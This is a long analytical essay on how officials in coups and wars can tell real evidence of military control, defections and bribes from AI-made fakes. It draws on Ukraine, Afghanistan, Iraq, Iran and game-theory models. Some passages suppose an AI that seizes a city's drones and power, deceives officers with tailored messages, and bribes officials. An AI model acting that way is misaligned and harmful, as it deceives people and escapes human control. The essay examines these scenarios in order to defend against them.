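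Punishment may not work, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a colonel will lose his command, a loss of 100, if he admits missing a deadline. If he reports a false capture, he loses the same 100 only if someone exposes him. Even if he thinks exposure is 90% likely, he expects to lose 90 by lying and 100 by telling the truth. If he lost only 20 by admitting the failure, he would do better to admit it whenever the chance of exposure was above 20%.

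About a week after the Bilyi Kolodyaz video appeared, the Russian defence ministry announced that Russia had taken the village, repeating the claim that the Russian command was supposedly punishing. The Ukrainian general staff said Russian forces were 10 kilometres away, NV reported.

Units may be most tempted to lie near a deadline. Kyiv Post reported in May 2026 that flag videos were appearing more often before symbolic dates such as Victory Day, when Russia celebrates the defeat of Nazi Germany. Officials should be more suspicious of a victory claimed when a commander is under pressure to deliver one.

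### Decoys, ship positions and satellite images

A forger can also fake an army. In 1944 Britain and the United States were planning to land in Normandy, but wanted Germany to expect the main invasion of France near Calais. In Operation Fortitude, they invented an army group in south-east England under General George Patton. They transmitted fake radio traffic for it, floated dummy landing craft of canvas and steel tubing in harbours, and had double agents report on its units.

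The dummies needed materials, crews to assemble them and guards to keep people away, though a real fleet would have needed far more. One person walking along the quay could have exposed them. But few German aircraft could get through to photograph them, and British intelligence controlled the German agents in Britain who could have checked from the ground.

Roger Hesketh, who served on the Allied deception staff and later studied captured German records, concluded that Operation Fortitude had misled Germany mostly through double agents and very little through dummy equipment. Three days after the Normandy landings, the agent known as Garbo reported that they were a diversion, and Germany kept strong forces near Calais for weeks. AI can imitate the most effective part of Fortitude, because a language model can write the reports of a dozen invented agents. Hesketh's findings suggest that a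 forger might not need physical decoys such as dummy landing craft, which a language model can't supply.

Software can make ships appear on public tracking maps in places they have never been. Large ships broadcast their identity and position by radio to avoid collisions, and public websites map these signals. The system cannot reliably confirm who sent a signal, so a forger needs only a transmitter or a way to feed false data to the websites. In June 2021, public tracking data showed a British destroyer, HMS Defender, and a Dutch frigate approaching within about two nautical miles of Russia's naval base at Sevastopol. Live webcams showed both ships still moored in Odesa.

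Aircraft broadcast their positions in a similar way. During the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, the rumour that Erdoğan was over Germany spread as text. A forger today could add a false track of his plane. To check it, an official would need to ask German air traffic control or someone at the airport.

Satellite images used to be difficult for outsiders to fake well. The Institute for the Study of War warns that Russian sources may start faking them next, because an AI tool in Google Earth lets users alter an image by typing a request, and people appear to have already used it to fake images of military sites. To check an image, an official can ask the satellite company for its own copy or buy an image of the same place from a competitor. Data from other instruments can also help. When footage appeared of a Ukrainian drone hitting a rocket depot in Crimea in August, NASA's fire-detection data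 indicated several fires nearby on the same day.

| Deception | What it costs | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| AI soldier added to real footage | A short drone flight and a video generator | A witness in the village, or defenders still fighting from it |
| Two soldiers raise a real flag | Often their lives | Another look the next day |
| Old footage presented as new | Almost nothing | An earlier copy, the wrong season, or damage missing from the picture |
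| Dummy vehicles or boats | Materials, crews and guards | A visitor on the ground, or heat and radar sensors |
| False ship or aircraft position | A transmitter or access to a data feed | A camera in port, or radar |
| Altered satellite image | Image-editing software | The company's own copy, or another satellite |

A second sensor helps only if the forger doesn't control it too. Three websites that show a ship's position, for example, may all rely on the same false signal.

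### Making a claim of control harder to fake

Persistence is a good test because holding a place takes more resources the longer it lasts. Suppose an observer would see soldiers in a village on 95% of days if their army controlled it, and on 20% if a few soldiers had only slipped in. Seeing them once gives a likelihood ratio of about 5 in favor of control. Seeing them three days in a row gives a ratio of 107 if the days are independent, but the true figure is lower because soldiers who hide well on the first night may still be there the next day. The test requires the observer, or someone he trusts, to see the soldiers in person, because a forger can generate a new video every day.

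A captured place is also better evidence of control if outsiders can visit it freely. In December 2025, after Russia had claimed the city of Kupiansk, President Zelensky released a video of himself at its edge. RBC-Ukraine's *Russian propaganda spreads AI-generated fakes about Kupiansk* (2025) reports that, according to Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, Russian propagandists responded with AI videos meant to show that he hadn't been there. Soldiers in Kupiansk could judge whether he had come, but people elsewhere again had to choose between videos.

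A guided tour is much weaker evidence than a visit where the visitor chooses the place, the time and, ideally, the road. In the 2024 scandal, the army had reportedly invited journalists to interview soldiers about victories in villages that Russia hadn't taken. If a side claims to hold the whole ministry, a visitor could ask to see the basement and the back gate, because the side would stage a photograph on the front steps.

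Some services are hard to run without holding the place they run from. An airport, for example, needs controllers, fuel crews and a clear runway before it can receive ordinary flights. An official can also test a claim of control by asking for something small at a time he chooses, such as turning on the lights on the ministry's top floor at ten past nine, and having someone across the street check. A side that holds only the lobby may fail this test, and a video prepared in advance won't help it pass.

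If an army has no reason to act for an audience, its behaviour can indicate what its opponent controls. In August 2026, footage showed Russian forces shelling a position in the village of Ozerne. Russian sources had claimed that their troops held ground west of the village, but the Institute for the Study of War concluded from the shelling that Ukrainians were in Ozerne. Armies sometimes hit their own men by mistake, so repeated shelling is better evidence than one strike.

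Statements and videos from opponents are weaker evidence of control. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Claimed It Captured Mohrytsia* reports that a Ukrainian brigade filmed itself in the village after Russian channels claimed its capture. The brigade may have been telling the truth, but a video like this could be faked as easily as the Russian claim.

These tests are usually easier to apply in a capital than at the front in Ukraine, because cleaners, drivers and shopkeepers pass ministries every day. A garrison commander 300 kilometres away lacks this advantage. He can send an officer to look, but somebody else may hold the building by the time the officer returns.

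### If an AI really controls the machines

Suppose an AI tells a colonel that it controls the city's drones and electricity, and then the lights go out when it said they would. The signal is genuine, so he needs to estimate how far the AI's control extends and how long it will last, rather than look for signs of forgery.

If the AI chooses what to demonstrate, it may show only the few things it controls. The colonel would learn more by choosing three districts at random and asking it to switch off the street lamps in each. It would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing if it controlled a tenth of the districts, and a 73% chance if it controlled nine tenths. He also needs witnesses he can reach without a network the AI controls. Otherwise it could black out his own district and invent reports of blackouts everywhere else. Russian sources have already mixed genuine flag videos with AI-altered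 ones to make the altered ones more convincing.

The ability to turn a service off is also different from the ability to run it. In December 2015 hackers cut the electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. The companies restored power within hours by sending workers to the substations to operate the switches by hand. The colonel should therefore ask the engineers whether they can still operate the switches manually. If the electricity company has removed the manual switches or dismissed the people who knew how to use them, an AI could stay in control much longer.

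Drones also need regular resupply. Small battery-powered ones can fly for perhaps half an hour before they need a fresh or recharged battery, and armed ones need more ammunition. If people do that work, the AI's power depends on whether they keep coming to the depot, so the colonel must again judge whom other people will obey. If robots do it and also guard the depot, this limit largely disappears.

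Control of communications can be real but temporary. SpaceX cut off Russia's access to Starlink satellite terminals on 1 February 2026. Less than two months later, Russia reportedly began putting its own Rassvet communications satellites into orbit, and its forces are reportedly already using them for precise drone strikes, according to the Institute for the Study of War. An army with radios, cables or couriers in reserve could replace a lost service much sooner.

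A few hours may still be enough to take power. The hackers who cut Ukraine's electricity in 2015 lost control before the next morning, but the coup attempt in Turkey was largely decided in one night. A colonel who correctly predicts that engineers will restore electricity by dawn still has to decide what his troops should do during the blackout.

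## What does a payment to an official prove?

The colonel in the blackout might also receive a message offering him $1 million to keep his troops in barracks. A payment is hard to fake only once an official has money that he can spend and nobody can take back, since a sender with no money can't provide that. Until then, he may have only a promise of money or a notice that it has arrived, and a forger can produce either as easily as any other message.

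An AI using a cloned voice can promise an official a million dollars as easily as a hundred. It can also forge a notice from a bank, or copy the bank's website and show a new balance. The official can test the balance by withdrawing some of it in cash, or by paying a creditor who will complain if the money doesn't arrive.

A small payment, even a real one, is weak evidence that a larger promised payment will follow. With $1 million, a forger could send $1,000 to each of 1,000 officials and falsely promise each another $1 million after the crisis.

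### Cash, bank transfers and cryptocurrency

Nobody can cancel cash remotely, but the recipient has to check that it is genuine. In 2001, American agents paid Afghan commanders in $100 bills, and the Los Angeles Times' *Operation Enduring Payouts* reports that many local merchants refused notes dated 1988, 1990 or 1993 as suspected counterfeits. Cash also leaves traces. Three car dealers in Kabul sold dozens of expensive vehicles to commanders, who often paid with consecutively numbered notes. Dawn's *Afghan warlords were paid $200,000* reports that bankers and money changers in Pakistan noticed more than 35 commanders making transactions of exactly $200,000. An officer trying to find out whether someone was bribing his colleagues might have learned more from a money changer than from a list of supposed defectors.

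A government can freeze a bank account long after the money arrives. According to the Washington Institute, Treasury Secretary Bessent said in March 2026 that the United States was freezing Iranian leaders' accounts and would "see who comes forward" to defect. An Iranian general who accepted a reward in a foreign bank would have had to trust that nobody would freeze that money too.

Cryptocurrency is digital money recorded on a shared public ledger, and whoever holds the secret key to an address can spend the money there. A sender usually can't reverse a transfer once the network has confirmed it, but exchanges and the companies that issue some coins can still freeze funds. In late October 2026 hackers stole more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that within days, security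 experts said about $3 billion had been frozen, while several platforms argued they couldn't stop transfers.

| | When is it final? | Who could trace it? | Danger to the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Once he has it and has checked the notes | Anyone who sees him receive, store or spend it | A search of his home, or robbery |
| Bank transfer | Perhaps never, if a government can freeze the account | The banks, and governments that can demand their records | The side he is betraying may have access to those records |
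| Cryptocurrency | Usually within an hour, although some coins can still be frozen | Anyone can follow the coins, but not always to a named person | Someone may steal his key, or link the coins to a crime |

An enemy who knows an official's cryptocurrency address can also send him $50,000 without his consent. The enemy can then show the official's superiors the public record of a real payment to support the false claim that he took a bribe.

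### Who sent it?

A payment shows that somebody has money and wants the official to have some of it, but it doesn't show who. *CIA Led Way With Cash Handouts*, an extract from Woodward's book about the Afghan war, reports that the CIA often hid its role at the start of negotiations with Taliban commanders.

The payment may even come from the official's own government, as a test of loyalty. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Americans telephoned senior Iraqis and urged them to turn against Saddam Hussein. According to Stephen Hosmer's 2007 study for RAND, an American research organisation, the callers spoke such fluent Arabic that the Iraqis thought Saddam's security services were testing them. The Iraqis refused to cooperate, and some stopped using the telephone. A deposit would not have settled their doubts, because a security service can afford to send one as part of a test.

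### Would the losing side pay less?

A payment identifies the likely winner only if the likely loser would not pay as much. But the payment may cost the likely loser less. Suppose a government pays a colonel $10 million from a treasury that its opponents will take over if it falls. If the government puts its chance of survival at 80%, the payment costs it an expected $8 million that it could have used later. At 20%, the expected cost is only $2 million, because the government will probably lose the treasury anyway.

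A reward payable only after victory has the same weakness. A promise of $10 million costs an average of $8 million for a side with an 80% chance of winning and $2 million for a side with a 20% chance, even if both intend to keep their word.

If 50% of eventual winners and 60% of eventual losers would pay this colonel, the payment has a likelihood ratio of about 0.83. It should slightly lower his estimate that the payer will win, for example from 20% to about 17%.

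The Afghan government had money when it fell in August 2021. Two days before the Taliban entered Kabul, President Ashraf Ghani met his ministers and his military and intelligence chiefs. An official who attended told the news agency AFP anonymously that $100 million in cash was available to secure the city, and that those present were told there were enough weapons, ammunition and funds to hold it for two years. "It didn't protect the city for two days," he said, according to The Jakarta Post's *Exhausted and abandoned* (2021). The cash may have been harder to use than he implied, but an officer paid from it would have been wrong to conclude that the government was about to win.

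A payer can also be rich without having any political support. Paying 1,000 officials $1 million each would cost $1 billion, less than a sixth of what the Binance hackers stole. After the freezes, they still had about $3.3 billion, enough for 3,300 such payments before laundering fees. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. A colonel in another country who received $1 million of it would learn nothing about whether his own army was changing sides.

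He might not discover where the money came from, either. Greig reports that the thieves used about 12,000 wallets and moved funds to a new one every 25 seconds. One researcher thought this group quickly sells stolen funds to Chinese money launderers, so whoever holds the coins may not have stolen them. The co-founder of Elliptic, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, thought the laundering was probably automated under human supervision, without an AI agent. But a capable AI could plausibly steal and move money in a similar way, so a large payment would be poor evidence that any people supported the sender.

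### Afghanistan in 2001

The CIA put its total cash spending in Afghanistan at only $70 million, some of which paid for field hospitals. Its first team arrived in September 2001 with $3 million in a suitcase. The team leader, whom Woodward calls Gary, put $500,000 on a table in front of the intelligence chief of the Northern Alliance, the main armed opposition to the Taliban. The usual sum was $200,000, but he offered more to show that the Americans were serious.

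The next day Gary gave the Alliance's commander, General Mohammed Fahim, another $1 million. Fahim welcomed him and asked when the United States would start to attack. In October, after weeks of bombing that had mostly missed the Taliban's front lines, Gary warned his headquarters that the Alliance was losing confidence. The Alliance could tell from the money that Washington was interested, but not how hard it would fight.

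One Taliban commander responded much more to force than to money. When offered $50,000 to defect, he said he would think about it. American special forces then directed a precision bomb just outside his headquarters, and the next day he accepted $40,000. If he had judged the Americans' strength by how much they offered, the lower offer should have put him off. But this is a single anecdote in an account that relies heavily on American officials, who were proud of the campaign.

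The paid commanders didn't always do what the Americans wanted. The CIA gave Haji Mohammed Zaman, an eastern warlord, $10,000 and a satellite phone, and he complained that it wasn't enough. He later got more cash and supplies for the battle of Tora Bora, where American forces hoped to trap Osama bin Laden. According to the Los Angeles Times, he failed to send his own men food or ammunition and announced a ceasefire with al-Qaeda. Hundreds of al-Qaeda fighters apparently escaped by paying commanders who were supposed to be helping the Americans. An officer who learns that a colleague has taken a bribe therefore can't be sure that the colleague will do what he was paid to do, or that the other side hasn't paid him too.

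### Afghanistan in 2021

Twenty years later, the Taliban bought weapons and surrenders for much smaller sums. According to the Press Herald, a police commander in Kandahar told a reporter that the Taliban had been offering $150 to anyone who left the government and joined them, then asked what the price was now. Police on the front line there had gone six to nine months without pay. An Afghan special forces officer said that some who negotiated with the Taliban just wanted money. Others took the American withdrawal as an assurance that the Taliban would return to power, and wanted to be on the winning side.

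The side offering $150 beat the side that reportedly had $100 million in cash. An offer may be small because the buyer is poor, or because the seller already expects the buyer to win.

Unpaid wages were a better warning than any bribe, because a policeman knows whether he has been paid and can ask the men beside him whether they have. They still didn't prove that the government had run out of money. Many of the police blamed corruption, and a government can have plenty of cash without getting it to the men who are fighting for it. But those men had good reason to doubt that it could organise their resupply or rescue.

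*Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023) also shows how a suspected payment can affect people who receive nothing. A former senior official told SIGAR, the American inspector general for Afghan reconstruction, that the Taliban would tell government forces that the United States was handing over their territory, then offer them forgiveness and 5,000 afghanis (about $60) for travel. Police who hadn't been paid for months left their posts. Nearby soldiers thought the police had made a deal and that the Taliban would now butcher them, so they ran too. A convincing rumour of a deal might have had the same effect on the soldiers without anyone being paid.

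### Did bribes stop Iraqi generals from fighting?

General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq, said that American agents had paid Iraqi officers not to fight. *US army chief says Iraqi troops took bribes to surrender* (Buncombe, 2003) reported that he had letters in which Iraqi generals wrote "I now work for you". A Pentagon official compared a bribe to a precision missile that killed nobody, and said planners had known how many generals would "call in sick". Neither man said which officers had taken money, how many had or how much they were paid.

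Hosmer's study, which draws mainly on interviews and interrogations of senior Iraqis, instead attributes the collapse to Saddam's misjudgements, poor strategy, low morale and American firepower. The Al-Nida Armored Division, considered the best in the Republican Guard, shrank from about 13,000 soldiers to fewer than 1,000 without fighting American ground forces. Its commander blamed air strikes and leaflets dropped accurately enough to show the troops that American pilots knew where they were.

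Both accounts come from people with something to gain. American officials could present bribery as a clever and humane way to win, while an Iraqi officer who had taken money had good reason to blame the bombing instead. A letter offering to work for the Americans was also easy for a general to write once he expected an American victory.

The two explanations are compatible, because a bribed general and a frightened one may both send their men home. Colonel A. T. Said, who commanded a 150-man Republican Guard unit, told a journalist that he had let his soldiers desert to spare their lives. Only five remained when he went home himself. Someone who saw only his empty positions might have concluded that the Americans had bribed him. The Washington Institute says that no high-level defections occurred in Iraq in 2003 and that many officials stayed loyal or hid. But officers paid to stay at home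 might look like officials in hiding.

There is good evidence that the United States paid some Iraqi officers, but little that the payments decided the war. At the time, officers elsewhere in Iraq could have learned even less than we know now about who had been paid.

### What was missing from the offer to Iran's officials?

Money can be a reason to defect even when it isn't evidence of who will win. The officer in the first example joins the challenger only if the chance of victory is above 69%, because he loses 90 if the challenger fails. If he receives a payment worth 10 to him that he can keep whatever happens, the threshold falls to about 62%. If a safe way out cut his loss from 90 to 20 instead, the threshold would fall to a third. A payment would have to be worth about 47 to have the same effect, and he would have little use for it if he were executed.

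The 2026 appeals to Iran's officials included no public offer of money or refuge, and the Washington Institute found other gaps. President Trump didn't explain how to claim the immunity he had promised, and nobody publicly guaranteed that senior officials would escape trial. The CIA invited Iranians to make contact through social media, but this was little use during the internet shutdown. Senior clerics heard no reason to think they would be better off if they defected.

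The institute points out that the CIA did better in the early 2000s, when it persuaded several Iranian nuclear scientists to defect. But those scientists were valuable for their own knowledge, and the agency didn't need them to bring a brigade. Defectors may also remain in danger after reaching the United States. Prosecutors have charged an Iranian and two Canadians with trying to kill an Iranian defector and his spouse in Maryland.

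It is hard to tell what better offers would have achieved. The institute could assess only public offers, and any secret payments that worked as intended would have stayed hidden. It also notes that many intelligence assessments predicted the Islamic Republic would survive the war. An official who agreed had a strong reason to refuse even a generous bribe.

### Can an AI pay an official?

By August 2026, AI agents could hold digital wallets, negotiate terms and make payments without a person approving each one, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026). Under existing American law, however, the agent itself bears no legal responsibility when something goes wrong. Hoppe (2026), in *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?*, calls this gap the real problem with such wallets.

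Banks are making people responsible for what their AI agents do with their money. Wells Fargo told its customers this in November, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). But the bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what its owner authorised. Bankers discussed this problem at a conference the same month, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

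These reports are about shopping and ordinary business, but the same problem would affect an official who received money from a minister's account. The payment used to be fairly good evidence that the minister, or someone with access to the account, had decided to send it. If an AI agent manages the account, the agent may have sent it without the minister knowing. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, similarly distinguishes permission to spend from permission to judge.

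An AI that nobody had authorised would have difficulty opening a bank account, because banks ask for the identity of a person or company. It could, however, hold cryptocurrency with only a secret key and a computer connected to the network. But it might lose the money if its developers shut it down or found the key, and exchanges could freeze coins that investigators had traced to it.

Legal enforcement matters less to an official taking a bribe than to a shopper, because he couldn't expect a court to enforce a promise to pay him for treason, whether a human plotter or an AI made it. With an AI, he also has to ask whether it will still be running when the payment is due, whether it will still control the funds, and whether a later version would honour the deal.

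### Escrow and payment in stages

Escrow partly protects against broken promises. A third party holds the money and releases it once the official has met an agreed condition. The official can check that the money exists, and the sender can't simply take it back. But the third party has to survive the crisis, resist pressure from both sides and judge correctly whether the official did what he promised.

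A program on a cryptocurrency network can hold the money instead and release it automatically. The program can check a date or a digital signature, but it can't tell whether a battalion stayed in barracks. Somebody has to report that, and whoever controls the report decides whether the money is released. A forger could fake the report to collect the payment, or the sender could fake one to avoid paying.

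Escrow can also help separate likely winners from likely losers if it pays the official only when the sender's side loses. Setting aside $10 million this way would cost a side $2 million on average if it had an 80% chance of winning, and $8 million if it had a 20% chance. The payment would also compensate the official, or his family, when he most needs it. The method works only if the sender would otherwise keep the money after losing. A president who expects to lose the treasury along with his office, for example, gives up nothing by pledging it.

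Paying in stages reduces what each side can lose if the other cheats. Woodward reports that in Afghanistan in 2001, the CIA sometimes promised a commander several hundred thousand dollars for moving his forces from one place to another. A challenger could similarly offer a colonel $100,000 for each night his troops stayed in barracks. If the money stopped after the third night, he would have lost only one night's pay and could send them out again, provided his government hadn't noticed the delay.

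Paying in stages is much less useful when the official takes most of his risk at once, as he does by denouncing the president on television. He can also be least sure of receiving the last instalment, because by then the sender may need nothing more from him.

The Taliban's surrender deals had the same weakness. In Laghman province, after ten days of negotiations over seven outposts, at least 120 soldiers and police reportedly handed over their weapons and got safe passage to the government-held provincial centre. SIGAR found that elsewhere the Taliban appear to have left alone some of those who surrendered and later targeted others.

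## What happens when everyone suspects the evidence?

The Afghan soldiers who ran because they suspected a deal may have been too ready to believe there was one. An official who knows how easily people can fake orders, flags and payments may make the opposite mistake and dismiss real evidence.

Widespread suspicion could also change who wins. It may help whoever already holds office, because people who are unsure keep obeying, or it may instead help whoever can take physical control, because soldiers can hold a building even if nobody believes a video of it.

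### Why manipulation can work on people who expect it

*Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond, 2011) explains why citizens often can't correct for propaganda the way customers can correct for a butcher's inaccurate scale. If the scale always reads 100 grams too heavy, customers who know this can subtract 100 grams.

In his model, a regime knows its own strength, θ, and citizens don't. If S is the share of citizens who attack, the regime falls when S is greater than θ. A regime with a strength below 0 falls even if nobody attacks, and one at 1 or above survives even if everybody does. In between, the outcome depends on how many people join in. Each citizen sees a figure for the regime's strength:

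x = θ + a + ε

Here a is the bias the regime creates, and ε is a random error that differs from one citizen to the next. Each citizen allows for the bias as well as he can, then attacks if he thinks the regime's probability of falling is at least p. The more he would lose by joining a failed attack, the higher p is. A regime that survives ends up with θ − S − C(a), its strength minus the unrest it faces and what it spends on the bias. A regime that expects to fall has no reason to create any bias.

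Suppose citizens attack whenever they see at least a probability p of success. Without manipulation, every regime with strength below 1 − p falls. If p is 25%, every regime below 0.75 falls.

Now suppose the regime can bias what citizens see, that a bias of 0.1 is as bad for it as an attack by another 10% of citizens, and that the typical error in what a citizen sees is also 0.1. Edmond's equations then imply that regimes as weak as about 0.34 now survive, and that all regimes between about 0.34 and 0.62 make themselves look like a regime of 0.62. One at 0.4 adds 0.22, and one at 0.5 adds 0.12. A citizen who sees a figure near 0.62 may be sure that some regimes would cheat to produce it, but he doesn't know whether to subtract 0.22, 0.12 or nothing.

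Citizens also can't pool what they know. Edmond shows that if they had very precise information and could act as one, they could work out the bias and overthrow every regime with strength below 1, at least when each extra unit of bias takes the regime more resources to produce than the last. When they act separately, each has to guess how the others will interpret their own information, and every regime with strength above 0 can survive.

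The next table shows the strength of the weakest regime that survives, using the same 25% threshold and cost of bias. Without manipulation, that strength would be 0.75 throughout.

| Typical error in what a citizen sees | Media pass on all the bias | Media pass on half the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.34 |

A greater quantity of information helps the manipulating regime here. As the errors in citizens' figures shrink, the figures cluster around the biased value, so a small extra bias keeps many people at home. More reliable information, meaning media that pass on less of the bias, hurts the regime. Edmond found that a given percentage rise in reliability hurts the regime twice as much as the same percentage rise in quantity helps it.

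In Edmond's model, more information means more separate outlets whose errors are independent, so a flood of AI-written posts from one hidden source doesn't add any. If the posts contradict one another at random, they make citizens' errors larger, which moves the regime up the table and reduces its advantage, so confusion alone doesn't help the government in this model. In a variant where the regime can choose how clear citizens' information is, regimes of middling strength make it less clear and strong ones make it clearer. By that logic, a government that shuts down the internet may be less confident than it sounds, although it may also just want to stop protesters from organising.

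AI probably matters more by making the first fake cheaper. Biasing the news used to require bribing an editor or controlling a newspaper. Kyriazis and Lou (2025), in *(In)Effectiveness of Signal Jamming in Regime-Change Games*, found that when even a slight bias is expensive and attackers risk little, regimes may pay for manipulation that saves no regime that would otherwise have fallen, but that manipulation always saves some when the first slight bias costs almost nothing.

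### If the forger is a challenger or an AI

Edmond also considers an opposition that adds a bias in the other direction, e, so that citizens see θ + a − e + ε. If both sides face the same costs, the two biases cancel exactly wherever the regime survives. A regime that is going to fall doesn't manipulate, so citizens see only the opposition's bias. In his numerical examples, the regime has lower manipulation costs than its opponents and still gains when information is precise, though less than it would unopposed. Cheap synthetic media could remove the regime's cost advantage, since a challenger no longer needs a television station to produce a convincing broadcast.

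Lukyanov and Makhmudova (2025), in *Public Communication in Regime Change games*, study citizens who take what they see at face value. In their model, the easier it is for the opposition to mislead these citizens, the stronger the regimes it can bring down. According to the abstract, a regime on the brink of collapse gives up propaganda. That prediction is doubtful, because both sides make the same effort in the paper's only fully solved case.

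An AI acting for itself might differ from both kinds of forger because it might not know how strong the regime is. Citizens in Edmond's model can't undo the bias because its size depends on the regime's strength, which only the regime knows. An AI that didn't know this strength would choose the same bias whatever the strength was, and people who understood the AI's aims could subtract that bias. Some governments may not know their own strength either. Russian units, for example, have reported many false victories to their own headquarters.

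Officials might also not know which side the AI was trying to help. They can adjust a government's claims about the regime's strength downwards and an opposition's upwards, but an AI that gained from a divided army might exaggerate in both directions. It could also tell each officer something different, whereas the regime in Edmond's model biases everyone's information in the same way. Tailoring the messages would make the deception more persuasive to each officer, but easier to discover if officers compared them.

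There is little direct evidence that people in a crisis reason as these models assume. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, fit a model of this kind to data on coups, but also cite laboratory experiments that gave its predictions only limited support. Participants often seemed to think fewer steps ahead than the theory requires.

### A ruler who needs people to believe the news

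Boleslavsky, Shadmehr and Sonin, in *Media Freedom in the Shadow of a Coup*, consider a ruler who faces two dangers. Citizens may rise against him, or one of his own officers may depose him, in which case citizens may protest to bring him back. The ruler chooses how free the media will be, which determines how likely citizens are to learn whether he is good or bad. If they learn nothing, they keep the opinion they already had.

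Suppose citizens think the ruler is equally likely to be good or bad. If they learn that he is good, a protest to restore him after a coup has a 40% chance of succeeding. If there has been no coup and they learn that he is bad, a protest to remove him has the same chance. If they learn nothing, nobody protests, whether or not there is a coup. An officer gains 100 from a successful coup, 70 from staying in the ruler's service, and nothing if his coup fails or he loses his post in an uprising.

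When everyone knows the ruler is good, a coup is worth 60 to the officer on average, so he stays loyal. When nobody knows whether the ruler is good or bad, no crowd will help the ruler, so the coup is worth the full 100 and the officer stages it. He also stages a coup when everyone knows the ruler is bad.

| Ruler's chance of keeping power | Citizens believe accurate reports about him | Citizens believe no reports |
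|---|---|---|
| No officer is able to stage a coup | 80% | 100% |
| An officer is able to stage a coup | 50% | 0% |

General disbelief has the same effect here as total censorship. It protects the ruler from popular uprisings but exposes him to coups by his own officers. A ruler whom citizens already trust has less to fear from a coup, because they may defend him even without fresh news. The danger is greater if the officer leading the coup knows more about the ruler than the public does, because citizens then treat the coup itself as evidence against the ruler and fewer of them defend him.

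Boleslavsky and colleagues compare the removal of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 with the 1991 coup attempt against Mikhail Gorbachev. The public learned that Leonid Brezhnev and his allies had removed Khrushchev only when it was over. In 1991 the media were freer, and protests began the same evening. Turkey's 2016 coup attempt followed a similar pattern, with crowds gathering within minutes of Erdoğan's video call. If most viewers had assumed the call was synthetic, he would have lost one of his best means of calling for help.

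### The liar's dividend

Once fakes are common, a person can gain by calling real evidence fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the liar's dividend.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) reports the best test, a set of five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched a report of a real scandal involving a politician, then saw an invented response from him. In some versions he falsely called the story misinformation, and either stressed how hard it had become to know what was true or blamed his opponents and appealed to his supporters.

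When the evidence was text, both kinds of denial increased support for the politician among supporters of either party. They worked better than apologising or saying nothing, but had little effect when the evidence was video. The denials also didn't reduce participants' general trust in the media.

The result for video may not last. Schiff and colleagues ran their experiments before the generators tested in 2026 existed, when viewers had more reason to believe a clear video was real. The text result already matters to officials, because they receive so many orders and reports of defection in writing. But voters have much less at stake in forgiving a politician than an officer does in deciding whether to obey one.

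A bare denial should hardly sway a careful official, because guilty and innocent people would both make it. It can still sway him by reminding him that forgery is possible, unless he had already allowed for that.

### The photograph from the Kahrizak mortuary

In January 2026, after Iranian security forces had killed thousands of protesters, families searched for relatives at the Kahrizak mortuary near Tehran. An Iranian news agency claimed that a genuine photograph of a woman standing in the mortuary's courtyard was made by AI.

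France 24's *How AI-generated images are being used to deny the massacre* (2026) reports that a different, widely shared image, of hundreds of bodies piled up in the mortuary, really was AI-generated. Supporters of the government used it to cast doubt on the real photograph. France 24's journalists verified several videos from the mortuary, including some filmed in the same courtyard as the photograph, and concluded that the photographed scene had taken place.

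Other newsrooms checked more material from the same site. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Iran crackdown* (2026) describes three videos that showed the same details as earlier footage: the brickwork, the cemetery's logo on the body bags, a bare tree, and a worker in the same jacket and trousers. BBC Verify examined 392 leaked photographs and identified 326 separate people, according to GIJN's *How BBC Experts Confirmed Hundreds Killed in Iran’s Protest Crackdown* (2026). Many of the bodies carried papers dated 9 January. The team could read 28 names and had matched five of them to deaths or burials reported on social media by the time it published.

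These checks make it very hard to deny what the disputed photograph showed, even though neither dealt with the photograph itself. The names are especially useful because someone who fabricated the mortuary photographs could have copied the brickwork from an earlier video and the names from social media, but would have had trouble inventing families who had buried someone. One activist supplied all three of Eurovision's videos and one contact offered the BBC its photographs, so there were fewer independent sources than images.

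People who sympathise with victims can also damage the evidence by trying to improve it. *The Real Iranian Women Protesters Trump Made Look Synthetic* (Alimardani, 2026) describes people using AI to enhance photographs of real prisoners until they looked artificial, which made the women's cases harder to defend. Caution can also do harm. DW reports that in March the Dutch news agency ANP removed about 1,000 Iran-related photographs after suspecting that AI had altered some of them. The agency probably removed genuine pictures along with the fakes.

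### When the doubt falls on the government

A government's opponents can also benefit from the liar's dividend by dismissing real evidence as fake. On 28 February 2026, American strikes hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Iranian authorities said about 170 people were killed, most of them children. Iran's foreign minister later posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves, and some opposition accounts abroad immediately called it AI-generated. Alimardani and Rigot (2026) report in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* that the photograph was real. They add that during the June 2025 war, some Iranians assumed their government was inventing or exaggerating civilian deaths until they saw the damage for themselves.

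People also doubted the government's footage of its crowds. In February the Iranian news agency Fars complained that opponents had dismissed state television's film of a march in Ilam as AI-made, according to The New Region. When users asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, about the film, it answered that the footage showed signs of editing but was unlikely to be entirely synthetic. Grok's answer doesn't settle the matter, because Tech Policy Press' *How AI Content Detection Is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (2026) reports that chatbots including Grok have given false verdicts on disputed footage.

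A government with a long record of lying benefits less from general doubt than one that people used to trust. It can discredit its enemies' evidence, but it will struggle to convince its own officers that a unit is still loyal or that the leader is alive.

### Gabon, 2019

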